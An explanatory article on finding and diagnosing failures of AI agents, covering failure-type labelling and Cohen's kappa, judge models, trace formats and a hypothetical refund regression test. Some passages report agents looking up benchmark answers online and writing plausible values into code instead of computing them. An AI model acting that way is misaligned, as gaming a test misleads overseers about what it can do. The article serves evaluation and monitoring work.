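Comparing different agents on the same task also helps explain failures, as it did with the wrong answer keys in Harbor's candidate tasks. Shi and colleagues found a coding task on which 14 runs, from five combinations of model and harness, failed in the same way, with 53 tests failing and one passing. The tests imported the new code under a name that wasn't in the instructions. A shop with one bad refund must be able to rerun the case before it can make this comparison.

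### How reliable are failure categories?

To decide what to repair first, developers need to know which failures are common. That means sorting many traces into categories, and the counts are useful only if different people would sort the traces in much the same way. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures this agreement:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each labeler uses each label. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For example, Shi and colleagues had two models judge whether 74 benchmark tasks were sound. The models agreed on 66, or 89.2%. Because both accepted few tasks, they would have agreed on about 57% by chance, so κ is 0.747.

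Shi and colleagues also studied why leading models fail on hard tasks. According to their main text, two experienced annotators labeled 200 failed runs using 12 failure types, with an agreement (κ) of 0.66. A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached a κ of 0.51 against the human labels and then labeled 6,028 runs. The appendix instead describes 182 runs labeled by two panels of three annotators, 18 candidate failure types and 5,898 runs labeled by the judge. There, the κ of 0.66 covers all 18 types, including six the team later dropped because agreement was too low.

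One of the dropped types was a mismatch between the instructions and the verifier. This means the annotators couldn't reliably agree on when the test was at fault, which a developer needs to know before changing the agent.

The judge's score of 0.51 is probably too high, because the team revised the judge's instructions over 14 rounds using the same labeled runs that produced the score. The judge and the human labels agreed with a κ of at least 0.5 on only six types. The table shows how often these six occurred across three models, each in two harnesses.

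| Failure type | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer to a short factual question | 23.2–27.3% |
| Specific bug in otherwise reasonable code | 15.3–22.5% |
| Passed the supplied tests but failed the hidden ones | 4.9–10.0% |
| Never produced the requested file or answer | 1.4–7.3% |
| Blocked by the environment, such as a missing package | 2.9–9.3% |
| Code with invalid syntax | 0.6–1.4% |

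Agreement at this level supports broad conclusions, such as that wrong answers and bugs are far more common than syntax errors, but not rankings of models that differ by only a point or two. Larger differences can suggest what to investigate. For example, the environment blocked GPT-5.4 in 9.3% of failed runs in Terminus-2 but only 3.5% in Codex, and an engineer could read the roughly 90 blocked runs in Terminus-2 to find out why.

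Labelers can agree on a wrong label, so a high κ doesn't show that the labels are correct. The categories also describe symptoms more than causes. "Wrong answer" applies only to tasks that ask for a short answer, so its share of failures depends heavily on which benchmarks are in the sample. A company that sorts its own failures this way will probably get different percentages.

### What the scores had hidden

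Kapoor and colleagues used Docent, a tool from the research organization Transluce, to inspect traces from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. In Docent, a developer writes a question about the agent's behavior, and a language model searches the traces for examples. The main analysis covers 1,634 traces from tests of web research (AssistantBench), scientific programming (SciCode) and reproducing published research (CORE-Bench).

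The inspection exposed a serious fault in a fourth test, the airline tasks of τ-bench. The benchmark's official code included an agent that learns from sample conversations, some of which came from the test. Kapoor and colleagues discarded this agent's scores after spending about $1,000 on its runs.

The same traces showed agents making expensive mistakes. One agent refunded $200 for a delayed flight when the customer was due $100. Another charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. In a pass rate, these failures count the same as a refusal to act.

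On AssistantBench, agents found the benchmark's answers online in eight cases, though at least two of them carried on without using what they found. On the other two tests, some agents wrote plausible values directly into their code instead of computing them.

Kapoor and colleagues also compared how often certain problems appeared in failed and successful runs.

| Test | Problem | Failed runs | Successful runs |
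|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Obstacle in the environment | 56.4% | 2.3% |
| SciCode | Obstacle in the environment | 43.8% | 28.0% |
| CORE-Bench | Obstacle in the environment | 40.3% | 10.6% |
| SciCode | Tool error | 97.7% | 100% |
| CORE-Bench | Tool error | 89.7% | 83.9% |

Tool errors were almost as common in successful runs as in failed ones, so finding one in a failed trace does little to explain the failure. Obstacles such as a crashed browser or a missing package look more important. But the AssistantBench figures exaggerate the contrast, because that test counts an obstacle only if the run ended without a final answer.

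People checked samples of 31 to 49 flagged runs for three of the questions and confirmed 87% to 100% of the flags. They did not measure how many problems the judge missed. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't tell whether a run would have succeeded without the error. To find out, they would have to restore the agent and its environment to the point where the error occurred, correct it and let the run continue, which was beyond their budget.

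### What changes in a product

All of these methods start from a run known to have failed. But a shop has no verifier for live refunds, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can fail silently, unlike a program that stops with an error message. The shop therefore first has to find its failures among many more ordinary conversations.

A judge's flags are less reliable when failures are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. On a benchmark where half the runs fail, about 95% of its flags are correct. In a shop with 100,000 conversations a day, of which 1% go wrong, it flags 900 bad conversations and 4,950 good ones, so only about 15% of its flags are correct. The high precision that Kapoor and colleagues measured on benchmark traces would probably not carry over to a product.

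Staff can read only a small sample of either group. A random sample of 300 conversations would contain about three of the bad ones. That is enough to show that the judge misses some failures, but not to find the rare ones.

A company may discover a wrong refund weeks later, after it has changed the agent's model or instructions or the customer's records, which makes the cause harder to find. It can't simply rerun the conversation on the live system, because that could pay the customer twice. The trace may also contain addresses and payment details, so the company needs permission and safeguards before sending it to another company's judge model.

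#### Recording the trace

Diagnostic tools are easier to share when traces use the same format. *AgentCompass* stores every run in one versioned format that includes the agent's reasoning, tool calls and responses, the computing used and why the run stopped. Its analysis software sorts errors by whether they came from the model, the environment or the evaluation framework.

Many companies already monitor their software with OpenTelemetry, an open standard. It divides a trace into timed records called spans, each covering one operation, such as a database query. Its conventions for generative AI add standard names for details such as the model, the tool and the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). A monitoring program can then read traces from different harnesses without a separate converter for each.

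The conventions make it optional to record message text and tool call details, because these may contain personal data. A trace without them could show that the refund tool ran for half a second but not how much it paid. A company therefore has to decide what to record before anything goes wrong.

Research tools are designed for fuller records. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, includes a viewer for reading an agent's messages and tool calls. Shi and colleagues' annotators used Docent, which showed the task's instructions and the verifier's output beside the trace. Product engineers can use similar displays, but they have to judge for themselves what the agent should have done.

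### Turning a bad refund into a release test

In a hypothetical case, a shop decides that from November 1 it will refund only half the price of opened coffee machines. On November 4, a customer returns an opened $200 machine, and the shop's agent refunds the full $200. An accountant notices the error on November 25.

An engineer reads the trace and sees that the agent searched for the returns policy and received October's version. The search tool had kept an old copy. The agent followed the policy it was given, so rewriting its instructions would not solve the problem. The tool has refreshed its copy in the three weeks since, so the engineer can no longer observe the fault on the live system and has to infer it from the trace.

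**Removing personal data.** The engineer replaces the customer's name, address and card number with invented ones, using the same replacements in every record. Software can find most card numbers, but a person has to notice that "the café on Mill Lane" identifies the customer. Rewriting the message loses some of the customer's wording, including any ambiguity or spelling mistakes that may have affected the agent. If an agent had confused two customers with the same name, giving them different invented names would remove the cause of the failure.

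**Rebuilding the state.** In a sandbox, the engineer restores the order and payment records to their state before the refund. The trace shows only the records that the agent read, so the engineer must invent the others or take them from a backup, which also needs cleaning. A simulated user replaces the customer and may not react as the customer would have if the new agent asks a different question.

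The engineer also has to recreate the fault in the search tool. The test first lets the tool store October's policy, then publishes November's, and then starts the conversation. If the engineer gave the agent the new policy directly, the test would pass even if the tool were still supplying outdated policies.

**Writing the check.** A manager confirms that the correct refund was $100. The check passes only if the agent issues exactly one refund of that amount to the original card and changes nothing else in the records. It fails a larger refund, even one that an employee might have chosen to give a loyal customer. It also doesn't assess how the agent explained the deduction unless the engineer adds a judge model.

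Before using the test, the engineer checks that a correct solution passes and that an agent that does nothing fails. The software from November 4 should also fail. If it passes, the test has not reproduced the problem. A second case, in which the machine is unopened and the customer is due the full $200, catches an agent that halves every refund.

This fault happens whenever the tool holds an old policy, but many agent errors are intermittent, so repeating the test before each release makes them easier to catch. If an agent makes a mistake in 10% of attempts, twenty runs have an 88% chance of revealing it at least once, compared with 10% for a single run.

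A collection of such tests doesn't measure how common each problem is. A mistake that happened once counts as much as one that happens every day, and customers who never complained may not appear. The shop therefore needs a separate random sample of recent conversations to estimate how often its agent fails.
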